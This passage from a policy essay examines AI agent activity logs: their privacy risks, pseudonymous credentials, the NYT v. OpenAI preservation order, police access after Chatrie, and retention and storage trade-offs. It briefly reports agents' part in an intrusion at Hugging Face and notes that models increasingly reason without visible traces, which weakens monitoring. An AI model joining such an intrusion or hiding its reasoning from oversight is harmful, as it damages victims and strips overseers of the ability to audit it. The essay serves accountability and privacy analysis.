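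*Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that agents can in some ways be more transparent than human assistants, because developers can design them to record their activities automatically. A human travel agent, for example, would be unlikely to write down every fare she rejected. But according to the Australian guidance, these logs can be very long, repetitive and poorly organised, which makes important entries hard to find.

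A complete list of actions may also leave out the reasons for them. The log could show that the Lisbon agent opened last year's invitation, but not why it trusted the dates. The agent's written reasoning might explain this, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The user's purpose can be even harder to determine. An agent card could include the goal the user gave, but users can lie about their goals. A burglar, for example, could describe his search for empty houses as research for a newspaper article.

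### The user in the log

Chan and colleagues warn that if agents take over enough of people's activities, information about an agent may amount to information about its user. That information may even be easier to collect, because one company runs the agent and can see everything it does. For example, a person who books a flight, sees a doctor and looks for a new job may deal with dozens of organisations that don't know about each other, but if her agent arranges all of this, the company running it knows about all of them.

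South and colleagues note that the credential scheme's identity provider could track where an agent presents its tokens, which would give another company a broad view of the agent's activity. They suggest giving the agent a different pseudonym at each site, so that the airline and the hotel cannot match their records without the provider's help. Another option is a verifiable credential, a signed statement that users can present without going through one central company each time. For example, the traveller could use one to show that her agent may spend €400 while keeping the rest of her identity private.

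Both measures also make an honest investigation harder. If an identifier lets the traveller match the airline's record with the hotel's, anyone else who obtains both records can match them too. Pseudonyms seem the better compromise for ordinary purchases, because the provider could still link them when someone has a good reason to ask.

A company's promise about how it will use its records offers limited protection. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 for allegedly infringing copyright by training models on its articles. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI normally removed conversations within 30 days after users deleted them. The Times and other publishers wanted evidence of how ChatGPT had used their journalism, a purpose unrelated to why people had used ChatGPT.

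OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations under that order ended in September 2025. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and the trial judge upheld her decision in January 2026. Wen and Li's masked interviews suggest that removing names may protect people less than it seems to.

The preservation order did not affect business customers whose arrangements with OpenAI prevented their conversations from being stored. A court that suspends a company's deletion schedule still cannot make the company preserve records that never existed. An agent's log would be more useful to litigants than a chat history, because it would also contain what the agent found in the user's accounts. A publisher could use it to see which articles the agent had read, and a divorcing spouse might use it to find out which hotels the agent had booked.

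### Police requests after *Chatrie*

The order against OpenAI came from a civil lawsuit, so a warrant requirement would not have prevented it. Warrants matter when the police want the log, and *Chatrie* gives users a good argument that the police need one. The Supreme Court likened phone location records to emails and calendars, and an agent's log might contain long extracts from both. The police probably could not avoid the requirement by asking for only one afternoon's log, since two hours of data was enough in *Chatrie*.

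The government could reply that the user shared this information on purpose. The Court reasoned that phone users do not share their location in the usual sense, because they do not mean for a company to see or use it. The government could argue that someone who asks an agent to read her email does want the company's software to use it. The user could answer that she wants the software to use her email to book her trip, not to inform the police. Her argument seems stronger after *Chatrie*, at least for the parts of a log that copy her messages, though the ruling covers only location records.

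The airline's record of the sale, by contrast, resembles the bank slips that the Court left unprotected in 1976, so the police may be able to obtain it without a warrant. The same may be true of the payment company's record. If both records contain the same agent identifier, the police could join them and reconstruct much of the trip without asking the agent's developer for anything. Each request might be lawful alone, so users would need something like the mosaic theory to object. The records would be much harder to join if the agent used a different pseudonym at each site.

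The police might also start without a suspect and ask a developer to name every user whose agent had looked up a credit union's opening hours in the week before a robbery. This would work much like the geofence warrant in *Chatrie*, whose validity the Court left open.

### Where to keep the record

No single arrangement protects users and also preserves everything an investigator might need.

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness |
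|---|---|---|
| Central storage by the developer | Investigators can compare many agents | One company holds records of everyone's activities |
| Storage on the user's device | The user can investigate without giving a company her log | A user who misuses the agent can delete the evidence |
| Short retention | There is less for anyone to demand or steal | The log may disappear before anyone notices the harm |
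| Access by warrant | A judge must approve police access | Employees, thieves and civil litigants can get the log in other ways |

Whether to store logs centrally or on the user's device depends partly on whom the record is meant to protect. A log on the Lisbon traveller's laptop would be enough for her to find the old invitation. A log on the burglar's device would be useless against him because he would delete it. The police would also need to obtain the device, and since *Riley v. California* (2014) they have generally needed a warrant to search a phone, even after an arrest.

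Storing activity logs on a user's device protects her only if the developer does not keep another copy. This is easier to ensure with an agent that runs on her computer than with one in the cloud, where the developer's machines have to process her messages.

The July incident gives some idea of how long a developer may need to keep its records. OpenAI learned of its agents' part in the Hugging Face intrusion a week after it ended. If OpenAI had kept logs for only 72 hours, the period that Chan and colleagues report for one of Google's services with a no-logging policy, it would have lost the records of the attack by then. Keeping logs for 30 days would have preserved those records but not the first messages from May.

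Logs for a personal agent may need to be kept longer. If the traveller bought her ticket in February and noticed the wrong date at the airport in May, a 30-day log would already have been deleted. The developer could instead keep each booking record until shortly after the trip, which the agent can work out from the travel dates, and delete her unrelated searches sooner.

Access to these records can be partial. Chan and colleagues suggest giving some people only statistics, and releasing identifiable records when an investigator shows a compelling need. They also note that the US futures regulator collects identifying information on traders whose transactions exceed a certain size. A similar threshold for agents could require more information from someone whose agents look up thousands of people, but not from the Lisbon traveller.

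An ordinary customer's full log should probably stay on her device, while the developer keeps a much smaller record. That record could list which sites the agent contacted and when, and include a hash of the full log so that any later changes to the log could be detected. The developer should keep complete logs for agents under test, since they would not expose any customer's private life.

The smaller record would still need strong protection, because even the name of one site, such as an abortion clinic's, can be very private.
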